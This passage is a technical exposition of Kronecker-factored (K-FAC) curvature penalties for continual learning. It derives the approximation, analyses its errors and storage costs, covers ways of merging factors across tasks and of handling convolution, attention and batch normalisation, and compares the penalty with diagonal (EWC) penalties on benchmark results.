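The diagonal penalty is ten times too large for the harmless change and about half what it should be for the harmful one. Suppose a second task's loss has a curvature of 100 along the direction (1, −1). The weights should then move 91% of the way to the new optimum, but with the diagonal penalty they move only 50% of the way. If the curvature of 100 is along (1, 1) instead, they should move 34% of the way but again move 50%, which raises the old task's loss about 2.1 times as much as the full-matrix penalty would.

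Tuning the penalty strength λ cannot fix this. Multiplying the diagonal by 0.1 gives the right penalty for (1, −1) but makes the one for (1, 1) 19 times too small, while multiplying it by 1.9 gives the right penalty for (1, 1) but makes the one for (1, −1) 19 times too large.

Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC) keeps interactions of this kind between weights in the same layer, using a small fraction of the memory and computation the full matrix needs. Martens and Grosse introduced it in 2015 to speed up training. Dangel, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025), in *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch*, list Bayesian deep learning, pruning and model merging among its later uses.

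### One layer, one example

A fully connected layer with $n$ inputs and $m$ outputs computes $h = Wa$, where $a$ is the vector of inputs and $W$ is an $m\times n$ weight matrix, and then applies its nonlinearity to $h$. One of the $n$ inputs is a constant 1, so the bias counts as an ordinary weight. Let $g$ be the gradient of the log-probability of a label with respect to $h$.

The weight $W_{ij}$ affects the network only through $h_i$, where it is multiplied by $a_j$. By the chain rule, its gradient is $g_i a_j$, so the gradient for the whole layer is the matrix $g a^\top$. The $m+n$ entries of $g$ and $a$ determine all $mn$ entries of this matrix.

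To build a curvature matrix, one first stacks the columns of $W$ into one long vector, written $\mathrm{vec}(W)$. The stacked gradient is $a\otimes g$, where the Kronecker product ⊗ replaces each entry of the first factor by that entry times the whole second factor. The outer product of this vector with itself also splits in two:

$$(a\otimes g)(a\otimes g)^\top = (aa^\top)\otimes(gg^\top).$$

The Fisher information averages this over labels drawn from the network's predictions. The inputs $a$ don't depend on the label, so the average affects only the right-hand factor. For a single example, the layer's block of the Fisher information is therefore exactly the Kronecker product of an $n\times n$ matrix and an $m\times m$ matrix. The curvature linking $W_{ij}$ to $W_{kl}$ is $a_ja_l$, which relates the two inputs, times the average of $g_ig_k$, which relates the two outputs.

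Ritter and colleagues show that the Hessian for one example has the same form, with the second derivative of the loss with respect to $h$ in place of the average of $gg^\top$. One can compute this matrix layer by layer, starting from the output. Let $S$ be the matrix for one layer, $S'$ the matrix for the layer after it, and $V$ that next layer's weights. Then

$$S = P\,V^\top S'\,V P + Q.$$

Here $P$ is a diagonal matrix of the nonlinearity's slopes, and $Q$ is a diagonal matrix containing its second derivatives. For ReLUs $Q$ is zero, which also shows why the Hessian and the Fisher information agree within each layer of a ReLU network.

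### From one example to a dataset

For a whole task, the layer's block is the average of $(aa^\top)\otimes(gg^\top)$ over all the examples. An average of Kronecker products is generally not a Kronecker product, so K-FAC replaces the average of the products with the product of the averages:

$$F \approx A\otimes G,\qquad A=\mathbb E[aa^\top],\quad G=\mathbb E[gg^\top].$$

The error in each entry is the covariance, across the dataset, between $a_ja_l$ and $g_ig_k$. It is zero if the layer's inputs are statistically independent of the gradients backpropagated to it.

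Prakash, He and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, name deep networks without nonlinearities, trained with a squared-error loss, as one case in which this holds. With a squared loss, a label drawn from the model equals the prediction plus random noise, so the gradient at the output is just that noise. Without nonlinearities, the gradient then passes back through matrices that are the same for every example, so $g$ is independent of $a$.

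They also note that the error is small if the inputs $a$ and gradients $g$ are jointly Gaussian. It is zero if the labels are also drawn from the model, because $g$ then averages to zero over the labels for every input. This makes $g$ uncorrelated with $a$, and uncorrelated jointly Gaussian variables are independent.

A classifier usually breaks the assumption, because large inputs tend to produce confident predictions, which have small gradients. Take the one-weight classifier from the previous section with $w=2$ and two examples, $x=1$ and $x=3$. Its predictions are 0.881 and 0.998, so the average squared gradients with respect to $h$ are 0.105 and 0.0025. The true Fisher information is the mean of $1\times0.105$ and $9\times0.0025$, about 0.064. K-FAC multiplies the mean squared input, 5, by the mean squared gradient, 0.054, and gets 0.27, more than four times the true value. The diagonal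 approximation is exact here because there is only one weight.

K-FAC can also assign curvature to the wrong weights. Suppose a layer has two inputs, two outputs and two examples. The first example activates only input 1 and sends a gradient only to output 1. The second does the same with input 2 and output 2. If these activations and gradients all have size 1, the true curvature is ½ for the weight from input 1 to output 1, ½ for the weight from input 2 to output 2, and 0 for the other two. K-FAC gives all four weights ¼. The rank of a Kronecker product is the product of its factors' ranks, as Prakash and colleagues point out, so K-FAC approximates a rank-two matrix with a rank-four one. The total curvature is right, but half of it restricts the two weights that have no true curvature on the old task.

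K-FAC isn't always better than the diagonal approximation, although continual learning benchmarks mostly favour it. George and colleagues proposed a correction in 2018 that combines some of the strengths of both. It keeps the eigenvectors of $A\otimes G$ and replaces the curvature along each one with the average squared gradient in that direction. This requires storing one more number per weight.

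### Interactions between layers

K-FAC as Ritter and colleagues use it also sets to zero every curvature entry that links weights in different layers, which makes the layers independent in the Gaussian posterior. They argue that interactions within a layer are the most important, but interactions between layers are easy to find. In a network that computes $w_2w_1x$, with both weights equal to 1, a small increase in $w_1$ and an equal decrease in $w_2$ leave the output almost unchanged. The Fisher information for the two weights is proportional to a $2 \times 2$ matrix of ones. Because each layer has a single weight, K-FAC and the diagonal approximation both keep only the diagonal entries and lose the interaction.

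In any ReLU network, doubling all the weights into a hidden unit and halving all the weights out of it leaves the function unchanged. A penalty made of separate blocks for each layer still penalizes both changes.

K-FAC can be extended to the entries linking different layers, whose blocks also have a Kronecker form for a single example. *Continual Learning with Extended Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2020) includes these blocks in its penalty, but for convolutional networks it uses only one block per layer.

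### Computing the penalty

Let $\Delta W = W - W^*$ be the change from the anchor. The penalty for one layer is

$$\tfrac12\,\mathrm{vec}(\Delta W)^\top(A\otimes G)\,\mathrm{vec}(\Delta W)=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{tr}\!\left(\Delta W^\top G\,\Delta W A\right),$$

which follows from the identity $(A\otimes G)\,\mathrm{vec}(X)=\mathrm{vec}(GXA)$ for symmetric $A$. No step requires the large matrix:

1. Subtract the anchor from the current weights to get $\Delta W$.
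2. Multiply it by $G$ on the left and $A$ on the right. The result, $G\,\Delta W A$, has the same shape as $W$ and is the gradient of the penalty.
3. Multiply that result by $\Delta W$ entry by entry, add everything up and halve the sum.
4. Add the penalties of all the layers.

In the two-weight example, $\Delta W$ is a row with two entries, and $A$ has ones on the diagonal and 0.9 elsewhere. $G$, summed over the data, is the single number 100. For the change (1, −1), $G\,\Delta WA$ is (10, −10), and the penalty is ½(10 + 10) = 10, as in the table.

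Ritter and colleagues print the identity with $\Delta W^\top$ instead of $\Delta W$, so the shapes match only for layers with as many inputs as outputs. Salari's (2021) master's thesis, *Kronecker-factored Hessian Approximation for Continual Learning*, builds on their method and gives the correct form.

Other mistakes are harder to notice. Dangel and colleagues warn that papers usually stack a weight matrix column by column, while code usually flattens it row by row. In row-wise order the block is $G\otimes A$. Both versions have the same size, so a program that mixes them up runs without an error but penalises the wrong combinations of weights. The trace formula avoids this problem because it needs no flattening. Another mistake is to multiply both $A$ and $G$ by $N$ when each is an average over $N$ examples. The factor $N$ must multiply only one of them.

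### How much there is to store

Ritter and colleagues trained a fully connected network on permuted MNIST with 784 input pixels, two hidden layers of 100 units and 10 outputs. Including the bias, the first layer has 785 inputs.

| Layer (inputs × outputs) | Diagonal | Factors A and G | Full block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 785 × 100 | 78,500 | 626,225 | 6,162,250,000 |
| 101 × 100 | 10,100 | 20,201 | 102,010,000 |
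| 101 × 10 | 1,010 | 10,301 | 1,020,100 |
| Total | 89,610 | 656,727 | 6,265,280,100 |

The factors for the first layer take up eight times as much space as its diagonal, and its full block takes up almost 10,000 times as much as the factors. In general, the factors need $n^2+m^2$ numbers for a layer with $nm$ weights, which is $n/m+m/n$ times the diagonal. This ratio is only two for a square layer, but it grows as $n$ and $m$ become more unequal, as in the first layer here. Because $A$ and $G$ are symmetric, they can be stored in about half the space. The full block grows much faster with layer size than the factors do. Lee and colleagues put the Hessian of a single 1,024 × 1,024 layer at 4 terabytes in single precision. Its two factors take about 8 megabytes.

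Including the interactions between layers would also be feasible for this small network. Storing the averages of input products and gradient products for all pairs of layers takes 1,018,269 numbers, 55% more than the factors for the separate layers. In a network of $L$ equally wide layers, though, it takes $L$ times as much storage as the separate factors, and evaluating the penalty involves $L^2$ blocks instead of $L$.

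For the first layer, evaluating the Kronecker-factored penalty takes about 69 million multiplications, compared with 6.2 billion for the full block and well under a million for the diagonal. The penalty is evaluated once per training step, regardless of batch size, but passing a batch of 128 images through the layer takes only about 10 million multiplications. By this count, the penalty can take more computation than the ordinary training step, although graphics processors are very good at large matrix products.

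### Carrying the factors from task to task

Online Laplace adds the new task's curvature to the old precision matrix. With a diagonal this is trivial, but a sum of Kronecker products is not generally a Kronecker product itself. Adding the factors separately doesn't work either, because

$$(A_1+A_2)\otimes(G_1+G_2)=A_1\otimes G_1+A_2\otimes G_2+A_1\otimes G_2+A_2\otimes G_1,$$

and the last two terms pair one task's inputs with the other task's gradients. Weight decay raises the same issue even after a single task, since its precision $\alpha I$ is one more Kronecker product to add. It is easy to handle as a separate term, $\frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\Delta W\rVert^2$.

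The most accurate option is to keep a pair of factors for every task and add up their penalties, all centred on the latest weights. Because nothing is merged, this introduces no new error, but storage and computing time grow with the number of tasks. Over 50 permuted MNIST tasks, on a network the same size as the one above, Salari measured 146.6 MB for keeping a pair of factors and an anchor for every task, and 2.9 MB for keeping one pair with added factors.

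Adding the factors takes the least computation but is the crudest option. If all $T$ tasks have the same factors, the true sum is $T$ times one task's curvature, while the Kronecker product of the summed factors is $T^2$ times one task's curvature. After 50 such tasks, the penalty would be 50 times too strong. Because the excess grows with each task, a single value of λ cannot correct it throughout the sequence.

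In Salari's experiments, the version that kept every pair of factors reached the highest accuracy on both permuted MNIST and a variant in which each task rotates the digits by a different angle. The version that added the factors together did worse. It usually beat EWC, but EWC did better on rotated MNIST when each task was trained for ten epochs, so a badly merged K-FAC penalty can be worse than a diagonal one. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of merging, because the version that kept every pair also kept every anchor, while the merged version had one. But Ritter and colleagues found that a single anchor did better than separate ones, so merging is the more likely cause of the lower accuracy. Salari also tried keeping five networks, each with its own merged penalty, which raised memory from 2.9 to 14.7 MB and improved accuracy only slightly.

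In *Natural continual learning*, Kao, Jensen and colleagues (2021) look for the single Kronecker product that best approximates the sum of products, because their training rule multiplies gradients by the inverse of the precision matrix. The inverse of $A\otimes G$ is $A^{-1}\otimes G^{-1}$, but a sum of several products has no such simple inverse. A plain penalty needs no inverse, so a learner that uses one can store every pair of factors if there is enough memory.

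Their method picks factors $X$ and $Y$ for which the Gaussian with precision $X\otimes Y$ is as close as possible to the one with the exact sum, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. Setting the derivatives to zero gives

$$X=\tfrac1m\left[\mathrm{tr}(G_1Y^{-1})A_1+\mathrm{tr}(G_2Y^{-1})A_2\right],\qquad Y=\tfrac1n\left[\mathrm{tr}(A_1X^{-1})G_1+\mathrm{tr}(A_2X^{-1})G_2\right].$$

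(The paper's printed formulas for $Y$ swap some letters; this version follows from the derivative.) Each combined factor is a weighted sum of the old and new ones, but the weights for $X$ depend on $Y$ and vice versa. Kao and colleagues therefore start from a guess and update both repeatedly, moving 30% of the way each time. The updates converge after tens of rounds and have to run only once per task. If the two tasks have identical factors, the result is exactly twice the curvature of one task, as it should be.

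When the tasks differ, a single Kronecker product generally cannot represent the sum of their curvatures exactly. Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs. The first task relies mainly on input 1 and output 1, with $A_1=G_1=\mathrm{diag}(9,1)$, and the second relies mainly on input 2 and output 2, with $A_2=G_2=\mathrm{diag}(1,9)$.

| Weight | Exact sum | Added factors | KL-minimising merge |
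|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 to output 1 | 82 | 100 | 50 |
| Input 1 to output 2 | 18 | 100 | 50 |
| Input 2 to output 1 | 18 | 100 | 50 |
| Input 2 to output 2 | 82 | 100 | 50 |

The KL-minimising merge preserves the total curvature of 200, while adding the factors doubles it. Neither distinguishes the weights that matter from those that don't, because a single Kronecker product can't represent that difference. A diagonal penalty would get all four of these numbers right.

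Kao and colleagues compared four ways of merging: adding the factors, adding them with a scaling constant proposed by Martens and Grosse, minimising the squared error, and minimising the KL divergence. They used curvature from randomly generated recurrent networks and from networks trained on two sets of tasks, keeping the networks small where necessary to compute the true sum. All four methods gave matrices that correlated reasonably well with it. As expected, the KL-minimising merge was far closer than the others by KL divergence, but the differences mostly disappeared when each method's matrix was first multiplied by the best constant. Adding the factors therefore gets the shape of the curvature roughly right but not its size, which matters for a penalty because it sets the balance between the old tasks and the new one.

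### Convolution, recurrence and attention

The derivation assumed that a layer uses its weights once per example. Many layers use the same weights repeatedly. A convolutional layer applies one set of weights to every patch of an image, a recurrent layer applies one set at every time step, and an attention layer applies its weight matrices to every word or image patch in its input. If the weights are used at $S$ positions, the gradient for one example is a sum, $\sum_s g_sa_s^\top$, and its outer product has $S^2$ terms:

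$$\sum_{s}\sum_{s'}\,(a_sa_{s'}^\top)\otimes(g_sg_{s'}^\top).$$

For convolutions, Lee and colleagues use Grosse and Martens's 2016 extension of K-FAC. It copies each patch into a column of a matrix, so the convolution becomes an ordinary product of weights and inputs. It then assumes that inputs are independent of gradients, that the statistics are the same at every position, and that gradients at different positions are uncorrelated, which leaves only the terms with $s=s'$. The result is again $A\otimes G$, with $A$ summed over positions and $G$ averaged over them.

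In a convolutional layer, the number of inputs is the patch size times the number of input channels, plus one for the bias. The convolutional network that Ritter and colleagues used has a layer with 5 × 5 patches, 20 input channels and 50 output channels, which gives 501 inputs and 25,050 weights. The Kronecker factors for this layer contain 253,501 numbers, about ten times as many as the diagonal.

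Kao and colleagues make the same argument for recurrent layers. They assume that the activity feeding into the weights is uncorrelated with the gradients coming back, which holds exactly if the network's dynamics are linear. They also assume that the statistics don't change over time and that activity at different time steps is independent. The last assumption is strange for a recurrent network, which is meant to carry information from one step to the next. With these assumptions, the curvature approximation is the average sequence length times a single Kronecker product.

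Dropping the terms that link different positions can have a large effect. If all $S$ positions had identical inputs and identical gradients, the true curvature would be $S^2$ times that of a single position, but the approximation would give only $S$ times. Eschenhagen and colleagues therefore distinguished two versions of K-FAC in 2023, called expand and reduce. The expand version treats the positions like separate examples, as above. The reduce version averages the inputs and sums the gradients over positions before taking any outer products, so it would be exact in the identical case. Expand suits models with a separate loss at each position, such as those that predict every next word, while reduce suits models that pool all positions into one answer, such as image classifiers.

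Neither version covers the interaction between the query and key weight matrices in an attention layer. These matrices produce the query and key vectors, which the layer multiplies together to compute its attention scores. Doubling one matrix and halving the other leaves the scores unchanged, but K-FAC gives each matrix a separate block and so penalises both changes.

### Batch normalisation

The derivation starts from the assumption that one example's loss depends only on that example's activations, and batch normalisation violates it. During training, a batch normalisation layer subtracts the batch mean from each unit's value and divides by the batch standard deviation, so each example's output depends on the other examples in the batch. Layer normalisation, which is usual in transformers, doesn't have this effect because it uses only the values within one example.

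The bias of a unit directly before a batch-normalisation layer has no effect on the loss, because changing it shifts the unit's value by the same amount for every example and the normalisation removes the shift. The true curvature for this bias is therefore zero. Ordinary K-FAC gives it a positive curvature because it uses only the response of each example's loss to that example's own activations.

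Lee and colleagues repair the derivation by keeping track of all the responses. Let $g_{nm}$ be the gradient of example $n$'s loss with respect to example $m$'s activations. The layer's curvature is then a sum over all pairs $(m,m')$ of examples in the batch. Handling each pair separately would cost more than 16,000 times as much as K-FAC for a batch of 128. But the examples are in random order, so all pairs of the same kind have the same average, and the sum simplifies to

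$$F\approx A\otimes G' + C\otimes(G''-G').$$

$A$ is the usual average of $aa^\top$, and $C$ is the average of $a_ma_{m'}^\top$ over pairs of different examples. $G'$ is the average over $n$ of $\sum_m g_{nm}g_{nm}^\top$, and $G''$ is the average over $n$ of $(\sum_m g_{nm})(\sum_m g_{nm})^\top$. The result, extended K-FAC, needs twice the memory and computation of ordinary K-FAC. Without batch normalisation, $g_{nm}$ is zero unless $m=n$, so $G''=G'$ and the formula reduces to K-FAC. For the bias just described, the corresponding entries of $A$ and $C$ are both 1, which leaves only $G''$, and this is zero because a shift applied to every example has no effect on the loss.

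Correct curvature is only part of what a continual learner with batch normalisation needs. The averages and standard deviations depend on the data, so a new task changes the network's function even if no weight moves. Lee and colleagues deal with this by treating each linear layer and the normalisation after it as a single layer with merged weights,

$$\tilde w_{ij}=\frac{\gamma_i w_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2+\epsilon}},\qquad \tilde b_i=\beta_i-\frac{\gamma_i\mu_i}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2+\epsilon}},$$

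where $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i^2$ are the mean and variance of unit $i$, $\gamma_i$ and $\beta_i$ are the learned scale and shift, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The penalty applies to the merged weights. If the new data change $\mu_i$ or $\sigma_i$, the network can adjust $\gamma_i$ and $\beta_i$ to keep the merged weights where they were. At the start of each task, the method resets $\gamma_i$ and $\beta_i$ so that the merged weights begin exactly at the anchor.

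On permuted MNIST, accuracy fell rapidly if the curvature ignored the links between examples. Penalising the weights, scales, shifts and statistics separately also did much worse than penalising the merged weights. Building the merged weights from long-run averages of the statistics, which fluctuate less than those of a single batch, helped only beyond about 20 tasks.

The larger test took a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image classifier, trained on ImageNet, and then taught it to classify birds, cars and flowers one after another. The table gives the final accuracy in per cent, averaged over the six possible orders. In the rows with frozen normalisation, all the normalisation parameters stayed at their ImageNet values, which makes ordinary K-FAC valid.

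| Method | ImageNet | Birds | Cars | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen normalisation, K-FAC | 29.21 | 67.05 | 74.24 | 74.20 |
| K-FAC | 50.37 | 70.49 | 85.98 | 88.45 |
| Extended K-FAC | 61.15 | 78.97 | 85.91 | 91.84 |
| Frozen normalisation, K-FAC, adaptive balance | 49.57 | 76.24 | 84.94 | 81.30 |
| K-FAC, adaptive balance | 65.31 | 80.09 | 87.35 | 92.14 |
| Extended K-FAC, adaptive balance | 66.57 | 80.30 | 88.07 | 92.56 |

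Extended K-FAC retained almost 11 points more on ImageNet than ordinary K-FAC when the task weights were fixed in advance. The fixed weights treat all tasks as equally important, so ImageNet's 1.28 million training images count for no more than the roughly 6,000 in the bird dataset. Bayes' rule would weight tasks by their number of examples.

In the rows marked "adaptive balance", the weighting changes during training so that the penalty and the new task's remaining loss converge to similar values. This requires no old data. It improved every method and shrank the advantage of extended K-FAC to 1.3 points on ImageNet and less than one point on the other three datasets. Ordinary K-FAC's error was substantial, with entries that differed from those of extended K-FAC by about a quarter of their average size, but a better balance between the old tasks and the new one could undo most of the harm.

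## Benchmark comparisons of diagonal and Kronecker-factored penalties

### The first tests of EWC

Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 400 units on three permuted MNIST tasks in a row. With plain gradient descent, the network forgot the first task while learning the other two. With a penalty of equal strength on every weight, it retained much more of the first task but couldn't learn the second properly. With a penalty proportional to the diagonal Fisher information, it learned the second task well and could still do the first.

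On a longer sequence of permutations, EWC's error grew only modestly as tasks accumulated, whereas dropout alone, which randomly switches off units during training, did not scale beyond a few tasks. The stopping rule in this comparison needed data from old tasks. Training on a task ended once the validation error over all the permutations so far had kept rising for more than five checks, and the network then returned to the weights that had done best on the earlier datasets.

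Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) published a replication under the original paper's title, *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. With early stopping, most tasks trained for only two passes through the data, because training stopped when the network began to forget rather than when it began to overfit. With ten passes per task and no early stopping, EWC clearly beat plain gradient descent on the first of ten permuted tasks, but average accuracy over all ten was similar. On rotated MNIST, where each task turned the digits by a further 10 degrees, EWC did better on both measures. The replication did not reach the original accuracy, and the researchers could not say whether tuning, architecture or limited computing power was responsible.

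The original paper also measured the overlap between tasks' Fisher matrices in a network with six hidden layers, to test whether different tasks use the same weights. When two tasks differed only by shuffling an 8 × 8 square in the middle of the image, the overlap was high in every layer. When the shuffled square was 26 × 26, the overlap was much lower in the early layers, but the tasks still shared weights in the layers near the output.

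Atari games were the harder test. Each experiment drew ten games from a pool of 19 that a standard agent can play at human level, and trained one network on them in random order, with returns to earlier games. Each game's score ran from 0 for random play to 1 for human-level play or better, so the maximum total was 10. Without the penalty, the total stayed below 1. With EWC and λ = 400, the agent learned several games but did not match ten separately trained networks. Each game also had its own biases, scaling factors and short-term store of recent experience, so the penalty was not the only safeguard against forgetting. To find out why the agent fell short, Kirkpatrick and colleagues ran the noise test described earlier and found that weight changes that should be harmless according to the diagonal Fisher hurt performance.

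### Fifty tasks on a small network

Ritter and colleagues ran 50 permuted MNIST tasks on a network with two hidden layers of only 100 units, to make capacity scarce. They combined diagonal and K-FAC curvature with three ways of carrying it forward: online Laplace, separate per-task penalties (which with diagonal curvature is EWC), and recomputing all the old curvature at the latest weights. They also ran Zenke and colleagues' synaptic intelligence, which rates a weight's importance by how much its movement during training lowered the loss.

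Online Laplace with K-FAC kept the average accuracy above 90% across all 50 tasks, almost as high as that of a network trained on all the data together. The diagonal methods did much worse. The choice between diagonal and K-FAC mattered more than the choice among the three ways of carrying the curvature forward.

They also varied λ, the multiplier on each new task's curvature, for online Laplace.

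| λ | With K-FAC | With the diagonal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Learns the newest task well; the first task fades slowly | Learns the newest task well; the first task fades faster |
| 3 | First and newest tasks do about equally well; best average | No good balance between the two |
| 100 | Remembers the first task perfectly; learns new tasks poorly | Remembers the first task well; learns new tasks poorly |

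At each of these values of λ, K-FAC had higher accuracy than the diagonal penalty on the first task, on the newest task and on average. If the diagonal penalty were only too weak or too strong overall, some value would have closed the gap. The diagonal approximation must therefore distribute the penalty wrongly across directions, as in the two-weight example in the previous section.

Permuted MNIST probably favours K-FAC. About 88% of this network's weights connect the pixels to the first hidden layer, and neighbouring pixels in a digit tend to be bright together. The input factor $A$ captures which pixels vary together, so K-FAC, unlike the diagonal, can protect the few combinations of pixels that a task uses and leave the rest free for new permutations, which use different combinations.

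In the same experiment, online Laplace, with its single anchor, beat separate per-task penalties, most clearly with diagonal curvature, as Huszár's double-counting argument predicts. A conference reviewer of the paper was surprised that EWC did so much worse than online Laplace with the same diagonal curvature. The reviewer noted that earlier papers had reported better results for EWC and synaptic intelligence, and suggested that the length of the task sequence might explain the difference. That fits with double-counting, which has little effect over a few tasks but a large effect over fifty.

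### Two halves of MNIST

Disjoint MNIST is a class-incremental test in which the network learns the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, with one shared output layer for all ten. Sang-Woo Lee and colleagues reported in 2017 that EWC scored just over 50%, about what a network would score if it knew only one half of the digits. They traced the problem to the output biases. While the network sees only 0 to 4, training pushes the biases for the other five digits far down, and training on 5 to 9 then tends to overcorrect.

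Ritter and colleagues tested values of λ from 1 to a million, with ten runs each. The diagonal penalty did significantly better than the earlier reported result, and K-FAC did slightly better still. Both needed a much larger λ than on permuted MNIST, though K-FAC performed best at a smaller λ than the diagonal penalty did. K-FAC also beat synaptic intelligence, but none of these methods matched Lee and colleagues' method.

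This setting calls for a large λ because the quadratic penalty can greatly underestimate the increase in the old loss. Suppose that after the first half the network gives the digit 9 a probability of 0.001 on images of the old digits. The Fisher information for the bias of that output is $p(1-p)$, or about 0.001. Training on the second half has to raise this bias. Raising it by 7 increases the probability of a 9 on the old images to 0.52 and the old loss by 0.74 per image, but the quadratic penalty is only 0.024 per image, about thirty times too small. With λ = 30, the penalty would be right for a change of this size but thirty times too large for very small changes.

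The error comes from using a quadratic approximation far outside the region where it fits. A more accurate estimate of the curvature at the old weights cannot fix this, because the diagonal entry for the bias is already exact. That may be why K-FAC gained so little here.

### Five image datasets

The third experiment by Ritter and colleagues trained a network in sequence on MNIST, notMNIST (letters in different typefaces), Fashion-MNIST (clothing), SVHN (house numbers photographed from the street) and CIFAR-10. Each dataset has ten classes and roughly 50,000 training images. The network had two convolutional layers, one fully connected hidden layer and a separate head for each dataset. The table gives the test accuracy in per cent after the whole sequence. The paper's own table is headed "Test Error", but its numbers are accuracies.

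| Method | MNIST | notMNIST | Fashion | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synaptic intelligence | 87.27 | 79.12 | 84.61 | 77.44 | 57.61 | 77.21 |
| Per-task penalties, diagonal (EWC) | 97.83 | 94.73 | 89.13 | 79.80 | 53.29 | 82.96 |
| Per-task penalties, K-FAC | 97.85 | 94.92 | 89.31 | 85.75 | 58.78 | 85.32 |
| Recomputed curvature, diagonal | 96.56 | 92.33 | 89.27 | 78.00 | 56.57 | 82.55 |
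| Recomputed curvature, K-FAC | 97.90 | 94.88 | 90.08 | 85.24 | 58.63 | 85.35 |
| Online Laplace, diagonal | 96.48 | 93.41 | 88.09 | 81.79 | 53.80 | 82.71 |
| Online Laplace, K-FAC | 97.17 | 94.78 | 90.36 | 85.59 | 59.11 | 85.40 |

K-FAC improves the average by 2.4 to 2.8 points over the diagonal penalty, depending on the version. Most of the gain comes from SVHN and CIFAR-10, the last two datasets. With per-task penalties, the two methods differ by less than 0.2 points on the first three datasets, but K-FAC scores 5.5 to 6 points higher on the last two. The diagonal penalty preserves performance on the early tasks about as well as K-FAC does but leaves less room to learn later ones, as one would expect from a penalty that restricts weight changes in directions the old tasks don't need.

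With only five tasks, using one anchor or many makes little difference. EWC even averages slightly more than online Laplace with the same diagonal, 82.96 against 82.71. Results on the individual datasets still follow the pattern expected from double-counting, with EWC better on the first three and worse on the last two. The paper doesn't report the spread across runs for this table, though, so a difference of a point or less on one dataset may be noise.

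As on permuted MNIST, recomputing the old curvature at the latest weights made almost no difference. It made the average slightly worse, by 0.05 points with K-FAC and 0.16 with the diagonal. Stale curvature therefore seems to cause little error when the penalty keeps the weights fairly close to where they were, and a learner loses little by measuring each task's curvature once and then discarding the data. This result does not extend to networks whose weights have moved a long way. An exact, up-to-date Hessian might still help, since the recomputed matrices were still diagonal or Kronecker-factored and had the same structural errors as the old ones.

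### What the best λ measures

Ritter and colleagues point out that the best λ would be 1 if the Gaussian matched the posterior. On permuted MNIST the best λ was 3, so even the K-FAC penalty was too weak before correction.

Ritter et al. and Kirkpatrick et al. both describe a penalty that is too weak, but in opposite terms. Ritter et al. conclude that the Laplace approximation overestimates the uncertainty, meaning that the Gaussian is too wide and lets the weights move further than they should. Kirkpatrick et al. conclude from their noise test that EWC underestimates the uncertainty, meaning that it treats some weights as unimportant with too much confidence. In that test, the penalty was zero in directions where noise did real damage.

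Huszár disagrees with them. He remarks that the Laplace approximation tends to underestimate the posterior's entropy. The Gaussian would then be too narrow and the penalty too strong, so the best λ would be smaller than the derivation implies. But this is a general remark about Laplace approximations with finite data, not a measurement on a continual learner.

The Gaussian behind a diagonal penalty can be too narrow overall and still too wide in some directions. In the two-weight example, the full precision matrix has a determinant of 1,900 and its diagonal has a determinant of 10,000, so the diagonal Gaussian covers less than half the area of the correct one. But along (1, 1), the direction the old data constrain most, its curvature is 100 instead of 190, so it is too wide there. Movement in that direction harms the old task most, which raises the best λ. A larger λ also strengthens the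 penalty on the harmless direction, which is already ten times too strong.

Some of the misfit would remain even if the matrix were exact. In the earlier example of a classifier with ten training points, the curvature at the minimum was exact, but the penalty for moving two units towards less certain predictions was still too small. A λ of about 1.6 would have corrected it for that move. New tasks often make a network less certain about old ones, so we should expect the best λ to be somewhat above 1 even with an exact Hessian.

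The optimiser can also determine the best λ. Salari trained a network on 50 permuted MNIST tasks with a separate K-FAC penalty for each. Accuracy improved as λ grew, until the gradients exploded at λ = 100,000 and training diverged. Multiplying λ by the task's position in the sequence also raised accuracy. The highest usable λ depends on the learning rate as well as on how well the Gaussian fits the posterior.

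Comparing values of λ between papers is even less informative. *Continual Learning with Quasi-Newton Methods* (Vander Eeckt and Van Hamme, 2025) used a λ for K-FAC 100 times as large as the one for the diagonal on two of its four benchmarks, and the same λ for both on the other two. *Does Financial Speech Need Continual Learning Regularization?* (On and Beigi, 2026) used a multiplier for K-FAC that was about 1/200 of the one for the diagonal. Both matrices are supposed to approximate the same curvature, so ratios this far from 1, in opposite directions, probably reflect how each program scales its matrices.

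### Later comparisons

*Continual Learning through Control Minimization* (2026) compared the diagonal of the Fisher matrix with the full matrix, using a similarity score that is 1 for proportional matrices and 0 for unrelated ones. The diagonal scored about 0.09, and the identity matrix, which treats all weights alike, scored about 0.01. The diagonal therefore accounts for about 0.8% (the square of 0.09) of the sum of the full matrix's squared entries. The diagonal penalty still reduced forgetting compared with plain training, but it did not do as well as the full matrix.

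K-FAC recovers some of the off-diagonal entries that a diagonal penalty omits, and its advantage varies greatly between benchmarks. Vander Eeckt and Van Hamme compared the two penalties on four benchmarks, with five runs each. They also tested their own method, which adds a low-rank matrix to the diagonal. They estimate this matrix by sampling points around the trained weights and measuring how the gradient changes in each direction. Unlike K-FAC, their method can capture interactions between weights in different layers. The table gives average accuracies in per cent, and the last column shows their method with 20 sampled directions.

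| Benchmark | Network | No penalty | Diagonal | K-FAC | Diagonal plus low rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST, 20 tasks | Fully connected, 2 × 256 units | 58.66 | 79.29 | 94.66 | 86.22 |
| Split CIFAR-10/100, 11 tasks | ResNet-18 | 50.52 | 61.42 | 61.05 | 66.39 |
| Split TinyImageNet, 10 tasks | ResNet-18 | 23.89 | 44.55 | 45.01 | 45.47 |
| Five image datasets | Small convolutional network | 33.00 | 70.62 | 77.55 | 79.23 |

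K-FAC gains 15 points over the diagonal penalty on rotated MNIST but shows no clear gain on the two benchmarks that use ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image classifier. On split CIFAR, average accuracy on each task right after learning it was about 71% with plain training, 64% with the diagonal penalty and 61% with K-FAC, as calculated from the reported average accuracy and backward transfer. K-FAC forgot nothing on average, but it learned new tasks less well than the diagonal penalty did.

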